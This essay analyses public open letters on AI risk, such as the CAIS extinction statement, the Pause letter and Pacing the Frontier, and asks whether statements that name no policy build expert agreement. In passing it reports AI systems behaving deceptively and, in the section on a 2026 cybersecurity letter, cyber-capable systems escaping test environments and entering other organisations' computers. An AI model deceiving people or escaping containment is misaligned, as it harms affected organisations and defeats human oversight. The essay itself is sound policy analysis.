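# Public statements on AI risk that name no policy: whether they build expert agreement and what they achieve

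## The statements and what each one asks for

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. It reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Extinction here means the death of every human being.

The CAIS statement is one of a series of open letters that AI researchers have signed since 2015. Some run to several pages, while the CAIS statement is one line long. The letters also differ a good deal in what signers commit to.

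Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on the methods behind current AI, headed the CAIS list. The chief executives of three leading AI companies appeared below them: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also mentioned AI professors from Chinese universities, scholars of pandemics, climate and nuclear technology, and a former president of Estonia. The only absence it noted was that of Meta's leaders. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Hinton and Bengio and worked at Meta, did not sign either, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). CAIS sorted its signers into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", but these labels do not separate researchers from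 people who run companies, since Hassabis and Amodei appear under the first and Altman under the second.

CAIS gave two purposes in a short preamble. It wrote that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that a succinct statement might remove that obstacle and open up discussion. It also wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures take those risks seriously, meaning that everyone knows this, knows that the others know it, and so on. Both purposes concern what people say and what they believe about one another, rather than laws or companies' conduct. DW's reporters noted the day the statement was published that it did not say how severe the risk was, how to reduce it or who should do so.

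### Four things a public text can assert

A public statement can make a factual claim, which is true or false regardless of what anyone wants done about it. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (September 2025), for instance, states that some advanced AI systems have already behaved deceptively.

A statement can also assert a priority, which is a judgement about what deserves attention, money or effort compared with other things. Evidence can inform this judgement but cannot settle it alone, because it also depends on what a person values and what else needs the same effort. Two people may agree that a danger has a one per cent chance of happening this century and still disagree about whether governments should make it one of their top priorities.

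Other statements make requests. The weaker kind is a preparatory request, in which the signers ask someone to build the means for a later measure without asking for the measure now. For example, they might ask a government to pay for research into how inspectors could verify that companies had slowed their work, while taking no position on whether the companies should slow. The stronger kind is a policy demand, in which the signers ask some actor to take, or refrain from, a particular action. A preparatory request also asks for an action, but it leaves open whether the later measure should be adopted. Someone who opposes any slowdown today can therefore consistently ask for the means to verify one, in case they change their mind.

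Supporting a stronger statement does not necessarily mean accepting the weaker ones. A person can want some kind of AI prohibited because of what it would do to jobs, and have no view on extinction. In most cases, though, a demand gives a sympathetic reader more ways to object than a statement of fact does. A reader who accepts the danger may still rank it low, or may rank it high and dislike the proposed remedy.

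The CAIS statement names no measure, but it is not neutral, because "should be a global priority" is a judgement about what matters. It also assumes that AI poses some risk of extinction and that people can reduce it. Someone who thought the risk was real but remote could decline to sign because other causes deserve more attention, and someone who thought nothing could be done would also have a reason to decline.

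The sentence contains no probability, date or explanation of how AI might kill everyone, so someone who puts the risk at one per cent and someone who puts it at fifty can both sign in good faith. "Alongside" may mean that AI deserves the same rank as pandemics and nuclear war, or only that it belongs on the same list. Neither reading implies that the dangers are equally large. The headline of the CAIS press release went further, putting the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", and in the same release the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for guardrails and new institutions. Those are the organiser's views and were not part of the sentence people signed.

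### Priorities and preparations

The earliest and mildest of the main texts is a letter on research, circulated in January 2015 by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from new technology. Its signers recommended more work on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", by which they meant systems that do what people want, and attached a document with examples of research directions in computer science, law, economics and philosophy. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) does not mention extinction and refers only to avoiding "potential pitfalls". It makes no request of any particular government, company or funder, so it belongs with the CAIS statement among the priorities, although it prioritizes a field of research rather than a danger.

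FLI's page is dated 28 October 2015, but the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge had already reported the letter on 11 January, in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), when it had just over 70 signers. The signers included LeCun, Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia. By the time *AI Magazine* printed the text as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the editors counted nearly 7,000 names.

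Pacing the Frontier, a statement by employees of AI companies that appeared on 28 July 2026, is the clearest case of a preparatory request. "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable current systems. The signers worried that AI companies may soon automate AI research, so that systems improve faster than anyone can understand or control. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing that work, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), published in *Fortune*, reported that they did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they did not want a pause but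 wanted to be able to have one.

Readers easily miss the difference between asking for the option to slow AI development and asking for a slowdown. Deseret News (2026) reported that the signers asked to slow the development of AI models until humans could be sure of controlling them, and then quoted a passage in which the signers say only that society "may need the option to buy time". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) came closer, with "an international framework capable of throttling AI development".

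The companies were more closely involved with this statement than with most. According to Axios, Altman told reporters on 29 July that OpenAI had helped shape its language. The blogger Zvi recorded in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it by the day after publication. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it.

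### Demands, and how much they specify

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), or Pause letter, dated 22 March 2023, contains the most complete of the well-known policy demands. It specifies who should act, what they should do, which systems are covered, for how long, and what should happen if they fail to act. Its signers called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key companies. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose it.

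The Pause letter also asks laboratories and outside experts to use the six-month pause to write shared safety protocols, with independent auditors to check them. It calls for new regulatory authorities, tracking of large stocks of computing power, marks that distinguish synthetic content from real, legal liability for harm, and public money for safety research. Its reasons include propaganda, job losses and loss of control over civilisation. Probably few signers agreed with every line, and the Future of Life Institute (2023) conceded within days that not all of them did. The letter explicitly excludes a halt to AI development in general, a limit that its short name leaves out.

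In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It is nearly as short as the CAIS statement, but it is a demand for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, but FLI's definitions vary slightly. The statement's preamble refers to systems that outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses "most". This difference affects what the prohibition would cover, because a system could meet the looser definition years before the stricter one.

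The demand does not specify who should enact the prohibition, although in practice only governments could, or who would judge that scientists had reached consensus or that the public had been won over. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed, said in the press release that it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures. That is a fair description of the conditions, but a company that wanted to build such a system next year would still be prohibited from doing so. The reasons for the prohibition are in the preamble, not the signed text. They range from economic obsolescence to extinction, so people who care only about jobs and people who care only about survival can both sign.

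The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026, but it does not specify any red lines. The organisers define a red line as a prohibition on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. In their answers to common questions, they give examples, including prohibitions on giving AI systems authority to launch nuclear weapons and on systems that copy themselves without human permission. They add that the campaign does not endorse any particular red line and that scientists and diplomats must settle the list. Governments could therefore agree on very weak red lines and claim to have met the request.

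The most recent statement has the narrowest demand. On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, published a letter on AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. It followed several incidents in which such systems escaped poorly isolated test environments and got into other organisations' computers. The signers want developers to keep these models off external networks at first and to adopt strict containment standards immediately, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). They also want an international body to set common standards and keep a register of serious incidents, which would eventually become public. Companies would have to report their containment failures to that body, according to Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026), though the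 letter gives the body no legal power and leaves its design to consultation with governments and experts.

LeCun did not sign this letter. According to Reuters, he thinks the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and are not evidence of a threat to humanity's existence. He and the signers are closer on the engineering than the list of names suggests. The letter describes some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as quoted by the technology site Lowyat.NET in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. A signer can demand better isolation without believing in extinction risk.

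### The texts side by side

The table lists the seven texts by date and classes each by the strongest claim its signers make. For the CAIS statement, the Los Angeles Times (2023) gives only "hundreds". The only more exact launch-day figure comes from *Artificial Intelligence Experts Warn That Minimizing ‘Risk of Extinction From AI’* in Complex, an entertainment outlet, and deserves some caution. The figure for Pacing the Frontier comes from a copy of the public list that akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved on the day of publication.

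| Text | Date | Organiser | Kind | What the signers ask | Open to | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter on research priorities | January 2015 | FLI | Priority | More research on robust and beneficial AI | Anyone | 11,251 on 6 September 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
| Pause letter | 22 March 2023 | FLI | Policy demand | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Anyone | 31,810 on 3 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
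| CAIS statement | 30 May 2023 | CAIS | Priority | That the world treat extinction risk from AI as a priority; no measure | AI experts and public figures | More than 300 on 30 May 2023 (Complex) |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | September 2025 | French Center for AI Safety; The Future Society | Policy demand, content open | An international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 | People and organisations "of significant standing or achievement" | Over 300 people and over 90 organisations on 30 July 2026 (*Global Call for AI Red Lines*) |
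| Superintelligence Statement | October 2025 | FLI | Policy demand, conditional | A prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold | Anyone | 71,390 on 26 July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
| Pacing the Frontier | 28 July 2026 | AI company employees; OpenAI helped with the wording | Preparatory request | U.S. support for an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development | Employees of frontier AI companies | 1,134 on 28 July 2026 (akrolsmir) |
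| Letter on AI and cybersecurity | 13 October 2026 | Scientists including Hinton and Bengio | Policy demand | Isolation of cyber-capable models; an international body for standards and incident reports | Scientists | 406 on 14 October 2026 (Arab48) |

These totals keep changing, so each needs a date. The Pause letter had a little over 1,100 signatures when Fortune (2023) covered it on 29 March 2023. The red lines call began with about 200, according to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*. Pacing the Frontier went from 1,134 signatures to 1,224 in a day. It had 1,324 by 2 August, when the software developer Simon Willison wrote about it, and the Deseret News article of 12 August gave 1,376.

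Two sites give very different signature totals for the Superintelligence Statement. The statement's own site showed 71,390 in late July 2026, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. FLI's main site showed 134,015 about a week later. Neither page explains the difference. The table uses the lower number because it comes from the statement's own site.

The last column can't be used to rank the texts either, because they were open to different groups of people. Anyone with an email address could sign the Pause letter, subject to FLI's checks, but only employees of a few companies could sign Pacing the Frontier. Of its 1,134 signers on the first day, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Across all companies, 267 signers withheld their names from the public list.

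### Where opinion divides

Defenders of the short statement argue that people have to agree on a problem before they can agree on a remedy. People who would disagree about any particular policy can still sign a statement that proposes none. Defenders also hold that once signers see one another's names, each can speak more freely about a danger that had sounded eccentric.

Others want the statement itself to make the demand. They argue that naming only a priority gives a minister or chief executive nothing to accept or refuse, and that a company can sign such a statement without changing what it does. They would accept a contested list of signatories, rather than an impressive one, to make the request clear.

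Some critics distrust the statements whether or not they contain a demand. Some suspect that talk of extinction advertises the power of the signers' own products, and the Los Angeles Times asked on the day of the CAIS statement whether it was a marketing ploy. Others say that such talk draws attention away from harm AI already does, or that it helps large firms shape regulation to their own advantage, which economists call regulatory capture.

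This quarrel is partly about values and tactics, but much of it is about three factual questions that someone could in principle answer. The first is why people sign. The CAIS statement is evidence of expert belief if people signed after reflection and the list reflects the wider profession, but not if they signed out of courtesy, loyalty or self-interest. The second is whether such statements change public opinion, since a warning that the public never notices, or forgets within a month, can neither build pressure for a law nor distract anybody from other harms. The third is whether governments and companies act differently afterwards. Defenders of short statements expect a broad warning to help bring about measures that nobody has yet agreed on, while advocates of demands expect officials to welcome the warning and do nothing.

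## The case for a short statement without a policy demand

On the day of release, CAIS director Dan Hendrycks told The New York Times that his centre had kept the statement to one sentence to unite AI experts who shared a general concern about powerful AI but might disagree about particular risks or how to prevent them (Roose, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, 2023). He said CAIS had not wanted to push for "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because that "dilutes the message". A week later, the Columbia Journalism Review wrote that the signers kept to 22 words because they don't necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it.

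Another of Hendrycks's reasons concerned who signed the letter. He described it to Roose as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private. Even inside the AI community, he said, people commonly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", meaning people who expect AI to end in catastrophe, though many would express such concerns privately.

The remark about the menu is a reason to keep the text short, while the remark about the doomers is a reason to publish the signatories' names. That second reason would also apply to a longer text, provided enough people would sign it.

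The CAIS statement's brevity also helped with the press. Reporters covering a letter with ten requests can lead with whichever interests them most, but this statement had only one point to quote. The blogger Zvi, in *AI 14 A Very Good Sentence*, was delighted that CNN and The New York Times had focused on extinction. The effect was stronger on headlines than on whole articles. Roose's piece also covered misinformation, the loss of white-collar jobs and OpenAI's ideas for an international agency, none of which appear in the statement.

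### What each added clause costs

Statements tend to lose signers as they add clauses. Suppose an organiser asks 400 people to sign, each clause is acceptable to 90 per cent of them, and people sign only if they accept every clause. If their opinions of different clauses are independent, the share who sign a statement with *n* clauses is 0.9ⁿ. A statement with one clause would get 360 signers, one with five about 236, one with ten about 139, and one with 30 about 17.

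The example exaggerates the loss because opinions on different AI policies are correlated. Someone who distrusts regulators will probably object to licences, audits and a new agency alike, so if one of these stops her from signing, adding the others doesn't lose another signature. Suppose instead that 320 of the 400 are sympathetic and each have a 97.5 per cent chance of accepting any given clause, while the other 80 are sceptical and each have a 60 per cent chance. Average support for each clause is still 90 per cent, made up of 312 sympathisers and 48 sceptics. But about 249 people would now sign a statement with ten clauses, instead of 139, and nearly all of them would be sympathisers. In the extreme case, the same 40 people object to every clause, and adding more clauses after the first loses no one else.

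| Clauses in the text | Signers left if opinions are independent | Signers left with a sympathetic and a sceptical group | Signers left if the same 40 people object every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 | 360 | 360 |
| 5 | 236 | 288 | 360 |
| 10 | 139 | 249 | 360 |
| 30 | 17 | 150 | 360 |

A statement can lose even more signers when people who like one clause object to another. For example, a clause that protects the free publication of AI models may please people who object to a licensing clause and put off people who support one. If nobody objected to more than one clause, each clause would drive away another 40 people, so five clauses would leave 200 signers and ten would leave none.

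Length by itself does little harm. A statement with ten clauses, each acceptable to 99 per cent of people, would keep about 362 of 400 potential signers, slightly more than a statement with one clause acceptable to 90 per cent. LeCun signed FLI's 2015 research letter, which came with a document of research topics, but not CAIS's one-sentence statement. The claim about extinction seems to have been the obstacle for him, so CAIS could have written a more widely acceptable text. It gave up some breadth of support to say something that people would notice.

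The assumption that people sign only what they fully accept is also too strict. Some signers of the Pause letter disagreed with parts of it, as FLI admitted, but signed because they liked its general direction. People probably treat most long letters this way. This again reduces the loss of signers, but it also makes each signature harder to interpret, because nobody can tell which clauses the signer agreed with.

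A count of signers doesn't show who declined to sign, and this may matter more than the number. A demand is most likely to put off the people it would bind. Roose noted that the Pause letter did not have many signatures from the leading AI laboratories. Two months later the heads of three of them signed the CAIS statement. This is probably the best real example in favour of Hendrycks's reasoning, but the comparison is imperfect because the Pause letter asked those same companies to stop their main work. They might well have signed a long letter that asked for little. Public debate had also shifted between March and May, and by the time the CAIS statement appeared Altman had already told a Senate subcommittee that AI could "go quite wrong".

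The Pause letter collected far more names than the CAIS statement because anyone could sign it. The trade-off applies within one group of potential signers, and it does not predict that a short text for experts will collect more names than a long text for the public. The CAIS statement's brevity helped it attract a varied group of signers. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter after the release listed signers from more than two dozen countries, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan, and from fields as far apart as philosophy and climate science. It is hard to think of a rule on, say, AI chip exports that all of them would have endorsed.

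The statement's brevity annoyed some readers who were close to the subject. A professor of AI, writing in Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*, favoured reducing any risk but thought that such wording was bound to create alarm, and that the statement should have explained the concerns behind it. A defender can answer that an explanation would have put off some signers, just as a policy demand would, because someone who fears engineered viruses would explain the danger differently from someone who fears that AI systems will escape human control. The professor's complaint still has force, since a reader who learns that experts fear extinction, but not how it would happen, cannot judge whether they are right.

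### From private worry to public list

Hendrycks's remark about the "handful of doomers" describes what social scientists call pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view but each wrongly believes that few others do. The error can sustain itself. In a laboratory of twenty researchers, for example, all might think the risk from AI is serious while each supposes that only two or three colleagues agree. They keep quiet to avoid looking foolish, and each takes the others' silence as a sign that they are not worried.

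The fear of looking foolish had some basis in 2023. The Center for AI Safety recalled in its newsletter that the White House press secretary had laughed at the idea of extinction from AI only a few months before the statement. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for hiding or misstating one's real opinion under such social pressure. *Threshold Models Revised*, by Macy and Evtushenko, cites him on the fear of disapproval. It lists both that fear and the temptation to let others do the work as obstacles a group must overcome before it can act on a shared interest.

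The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled how such a group might begin to act. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), he defined a person's threshold as the share of the group that the person would have to see act before joining in, which is the point at which the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. His main example was a riot, but he meant the model for any choice between two options that depends on how many others have chosen each, such as whether to go on strike or whether to walk out of a boring lecture.

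Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99 people. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. This brings in the person with a threshold of 1, the two of them bring in the next, and so on until all 100 are rioting. He then replaced the person whose threshold was 1 with a second person whose threshold was 2. Now the first person breaks a window and nobody follows. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as respectable citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

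The same reasoning applies to signatures. Suppose that three of the twenty researchers will sign a statement without company, five will sign once they see three names, and the remaining twelve need to see seven. The three sign first, the five follow, and with eight names on the list the other twelve come in. In Granovetter's notation, *r(t)* is the share of the group who have acted by step *t*, and *F(x)* is the share whose threshold is *x* or lower, so that

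*r(t + 1) = F(r(t))*.

The share of signers rises from 0 to 15 per cent, then to 40, then to 100. The process stops when *F(r) = r*, that is, when everyone whom the current number of signatures can persuade has already signed. If one of the first three signers had needed to see three names before signing, the process would have stopped at two signatures, with eighteen worried researchers still silent.

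This makes the number of signatures lost to an extra clause harder to predict than the earlier arithmetic suggested. If one of the three early signers objects to a clause about licences, the organiser loses her signature and, unless someone else can take her place, seventeen more from people who had no objection to the clause. The organiser would lose only one signature if a late signer objected. A short text is therefore most valuable at the beginning, when the organiser has few people who will go first and needs to keep them all.

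Hendrycks's account of how he collected the names fits the model closely. In *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said the main barrier had been asking people in the right order. He had kept track of where people stood on AI safety, and had a sense of who would sign without any friends on the list, who would need two or three, and who would need seven. He asked them in that order over about a month. He thought that sending the same email to everybody at once "would have completely failed". Roose's report is consistent with this: the statement went first to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and from there to several of the major AI companies, where some employees signed.

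Granovetter's model doesn't by itself explain why a mass email would fail. In his square, people keep watching and can join at any time, so the order in which they are approached doesn't matter. If Hendrycks had written to all twenty researchers in the example at once, three would have signed, and the others could have followed as the names appeared. Hendrycks's claim needs a further assumption, such as that people rarely return to a request they have ignored. That seems plausible for busy professors and chief executives. He also spoke of friends, which suggests that his signers cared about who had signed as well as how many, and a mass email can't be tailored to that. Still, nobody tried a mass email, and his certainty that it would have failed is the judgement of an organiser whose own method had worked.

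Collecting names privately also lowers the thresholds. The first person to riot may be arrested while others are still deciding whether to join, but the first person to sign an unpublished statement risks very little, because the public will see that name only alongside the others. According to Roose, CAIS had more than 350 names by the day of release, so no signer had to look eccentric by going public alone.

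CAIS hoped that publishing the names would create common knowledge, meaning that people would know who had signed and also know that others knew. Private canvassing cannot do this. While the list is private, a late signer may know that seven friends have signed, but not who else knows it. Once the list is in the newspapers, a researcher can assume that her head of department has seen it, and that he assumes she has too. She can bring up AI risk at lunch without first explaining that serious people worry about it. An anonymous survey with widely reported results could also make the number of worried experts common knowledge, but researchers could not learn from it which colleagues would back them up.

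### "We Will Not Be Divided"

"We Will Not Be Divided", a February 2026 letter from Google and OpenAI employees, states this purpose more openly than the CAIS statement does. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to loosen their restrictions on military use, and Anthropic had refused to let it use the company's models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The employees feared that their companies would agree to what Anthropic had refused, and they accused officials of playing on each company's fear that the other would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits on military AI*.

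The number of signers grew quickly. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic style red lines* reported nearly 50 from OpenAI and 175 from Google. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* later reported over 450, almost 400 of them from Google, and TechRadar after that reported nearly a thousand. This growth could mean that some people were waiting to see others sign first, or just that the news was reaching more employees each day.

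About half of the signers Engadget counted had withheld their names. All were verified as current employees, so readers could trust the total, but a colleague waiting for particular friends to sign would have learned little from it. The organisers, who said they had no ties to any AI company, party or advocacy group, seem to have accepted a weaker signal to get more signatures. The anonymity also suggests that many employees still thought it risky to sign publicly.

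"We Will Not Be Divided" also contains a demand. The signers asked the leaders of both companies to stand together and continue to refuse the Pentagon's requests, in a passage that Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* quoted. People can learn where others stand on a demand just as well as on a concern. The argument from common knowledge therefore supports public lists in general, and it supports leaving out the demand only when people who share the concern disagree about what to do. These employees probably disagreed little about that, since they were asking their leaders to keep to an existing position on two specific uses of AI. The experts whom Hendrycks approached had no such shared position.

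### Agreement without a shared theory

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that participants in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, without settling the deeper principle. For example, two legislators may vote to abolish the death penalty, one because she thinks killing is wrong and the other because he thinks courts make too many mistakes.

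The CAIS statement differs from the agreements in Sunstein's 1995 account. There, people who disagree about an abstraction move to something more particular, whereas the CAIS signers disagreed about particulars and moved to a general priority. Sunstein's later essay, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), covers both kinds. In it he distinguished agreements on particular practices from agreements on abstract formulations such as freedom of speech, which he considered crucial to making constitutions. People can adopt a guarantee of free speech while disagreeing about whether it protects, for example, tobacco advertising. The comparison is somewhat too favourable to the CAIS statement, because courts normally decide what a constitution's phrases require, but no one has the job of deciding what a "global priority" requires.

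Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI in *Bridging the Gap* (2021), two years before the CAIS statement. They saw a loose split between researchers working on present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those worried about much more capable future systems. They thought the two groups could support the same policies for different reasons when their disagreement was hard to resolve and the practical need was urgent. For instance, both might want researchers to take more care before publishing work that others could misuse, one group because of criminals and disinformation, the other because of the long-term danger of releasing advanced AI openly. Stix and Maas also suggested rules on military AI, measures against AI-generated disinformation and limits on tools that manipulate citizens.

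Stix and Maas's historical examples give the short statement mixed support. In the early 2000s, a public quarrel between two leading figures in nanotechnology, Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, left outsiders with a caricature of the field and may have reduced its political influence, which is a reason to present a united front. But Stix and Maas's best example of success is the group of scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty. They attribute the scientists' influence partly to strong agreement on concrete policy goals, which the CAIS signers, as a group, did not have. The scientists also built relationships with officials and with their Soviet counterparts, so concrete goals don't fully explain their influence.

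Stix and Maas acknowledged that such agreements have weaknesses. People who have never examined their differences may not notice where their agreement ends until a new question divides them. An early agreement can also cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. They warned most strongly against agreements that settle on vague principles, such as that developers should act responsibly. They called this a "worst-of-both-worlds" outcome, because people stop arguing openly about their principles and get no usable policy in return. They advised keeping any agreement close to concrete, actionable goals.

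Stix and Maas were writing about agreements that are supposed to deliver policy. The CAIS statement looks weak by their standard because it has no actionable goal, but CAIS had a more modest aim. The warning from Stix and Maas applies fully only if a statement of concern replaces debate about policy measures, and in this case that debate continued elsewhere. A week before the statement, Altman and two colleagues had proposed an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Altman also supported licences for the makers of the most advanced models.

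About a week after the release, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) endorsed several proposals from researchers concerned with present harms. One would make developers legally liable for the damage their systems cause, whether through copyright infringement or help with chemical weapons. Another would let people override an AI system's decisions. This is very close to what Stix and Maas had recommended, since an illustrator and someone who fears extinction can both support the same liability rule. CAIS published these proposals separately and did not need Altman's or Hinton's signature on them. Defenders of the short statement can reasonably describe this as a sequence, in which a broad text establishes the concern and narrower texts, with fewer supporters, propose remedies.

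### When the talk turns to measures

The sequence works only if the broad agreement is still useful once people start to discuss what to do. Some evidence suggests that even those most worried about AI then disagree sharply. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with people in the AI safety movement, who were asked about its mistakes. Some considered the campaign for a pause in AI development unhelpful. Others thought the movement had gone wrong by ignoring policy for so long, or by supporting the leading AI companies and so encouraging a race between them.

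The interviews can't show how common each opinion is. The interviewer chose people partly at random and partly for their seniority and variety of views, and warned that they might not represent the movement. Nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the movement's oldest and most influential organisations. Interviewees also understood the questions in somewhat different ways. But even a few such answers show that a person can take the danger seriously and still think a pause is a mistake.

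Hendrycks kept the sentence short because he expected disagreements of this kind, and the interviews support his prediction that a demand would have divided the people he wanted to unite. They give less support to the hope that agreement on the danger makes it easier to agree on a remedy. None of the interviewees seems to have stopped worrying about AI because others wanted a pause, so the shared concern can apparently survive an argument about measures, but it doesn't settle the argument. Some interviewees even counted support for the leading companies among the movement's errors, while the heads of three such companies were near the top of the CAIS list of signatories.

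A shared concern may still change what people argue about. Two people who both accept the danger can argue about whether a pause would reduce it, and evidence about verification or Chinese laboratories is relevant to both. If one of them thinks the danger is science fiction, the same evidence does not help resolve their disagreement. This benefit is modest and depends on the signers having meant roughly the same thing by the statement.

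### Whether the experts were really hiding their views

Pluralistic ignorance can explain the silence before 2023 only if many experts were already worried, most of them kept it to themselves, and they underestimated how many colleagues felt the same. The public record makes it hard to believe that the subject was taboo everywhere. In 2016 Stuart Russell and Allan Dafoe published an article in MIT Technology Review titled "Yes, the experts are worried about the existential risk of artificial intelligence". In 2021 Stix and Maas, who cited the article, described researchers with long-term worries as a recognisable community.

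That is consistent with Hendrycks's claim that people underestimated how many researchers were worried. A researcher could have read Russell's article and concluded that Russell was worried and the professor in the next office was not. But it does narrow the claim, because the opinion was already known by 2023. The statement could reveal only how widely it was held, and perhaps the names of some people nobody had suspected of holding it.

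Some experts were also quiet for reasons other than misjudging their colleagues' views. Roose reported that Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the potential harms of AI. Someone in that position may know what other researchers think and still hold back because of an employer. A signed statement can help if the employer's own leaders sign it, as Hassabis did, but resigning also frees an expert to speak.

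Hinton's case also suggests a different explanation. The Center for AI Safety quoted him as saying that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even longer, and that he obviously no longer thought so. If many other signers had also changed their minds after seeing the latest systems, much of the apparent silence before 2023 was a lack of concern, and the list recorded a new belief instead of one they had kept private. Altman doesn't fit the explanation of private worry either, since he had already given his warning to the Senate in public.

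The threshold model can't be used to tell which of these explanations is right. Granovetter warned that it is hazardous to infer what individuals want from what a group does. Experts could have been widely concerned in 2022 and still stayed silent, because a gap in the thresholds can keep a worried group quiet. Likewise, the 350 people who signed in 2023 had not necessarily all been waiting to speak, since some may have signed mainly because seven of their friends had.

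Hendrycks was better placed than most to know, because he had spent about a month asking people for their signatures and had followed their views on AI safety for longer. But he was promoting the statement when he spoke to Roose, and he gave no figures. Measuring pluralistic ignorance would have required asking a sample of AI researchers, before the release, how worried they were and how worried they thought their colleagues were. If they had rated their colleagues' worry much lower than their own, and the gap had closed after 30 May, Hendrycks's account would have strong support.

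## The case for putting a demand in the statement

People who want such statements to include a demand would argue that even if the CAIS statement brought a hidden worry into the open, as Hendrycks claimed, it didn't require anyone to act differently. Their argument has several premises, and a reader can accept some without accepting the others.

The case for including a demand starts from the idea that a text commits its signers only if some later act of theirs would go against it. A company head who signed the Pause letter and began training a larger model a week later would plainly have broken his word. It is hard to name an act that would break the CAIS statement, because a "global priority" has no budget or deadline. The premise is slightly too strong, since people can also contradict a text by what they say. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence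 For Now*, thought that many people had become much worse on AI risk since 2023, and that it would be interesting to ask the CAIS signers to reaffirm the statement.

If a company gives up nothing by signing, its signature is no evidence of its plans. A firm that would slow down if the danger grew and a firm that would race regardless can both sign a statement that only names a priority. A demand would force the second firm either to refuse publicly or to make a promise it might later be seen to break. But a refusal is hard to interpret. A chief executive might have declined to sign the Pause letter because he meant to race, because he thought a six-month pause would be useless, or because he expected foreign rivals to ignore it.

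Advocates of demands argue that officials need something to accept or reject. The CAIS statement gives a minister who agrees with it nothing to fund or forbid, whereas the Pause letter specified which systems to pause and for how long, so a civil servant could have started drafting an order from it. However, officials may lack political cover more than they lack proposals. A commenter on Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, who claimed to speak to policymakers occasionally, thought that credible public signals let them take a much wider range of actions. Another thought that employees' letters work when they put pressure on the signers' own managers, as when OpenAI's staff wrote to the board to get Altman back. These are only two blog comments, but the OpenAI example illustrates what advocates of demands have in mind, because the staff told the people who could grant their demand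 exactly what they wanted.

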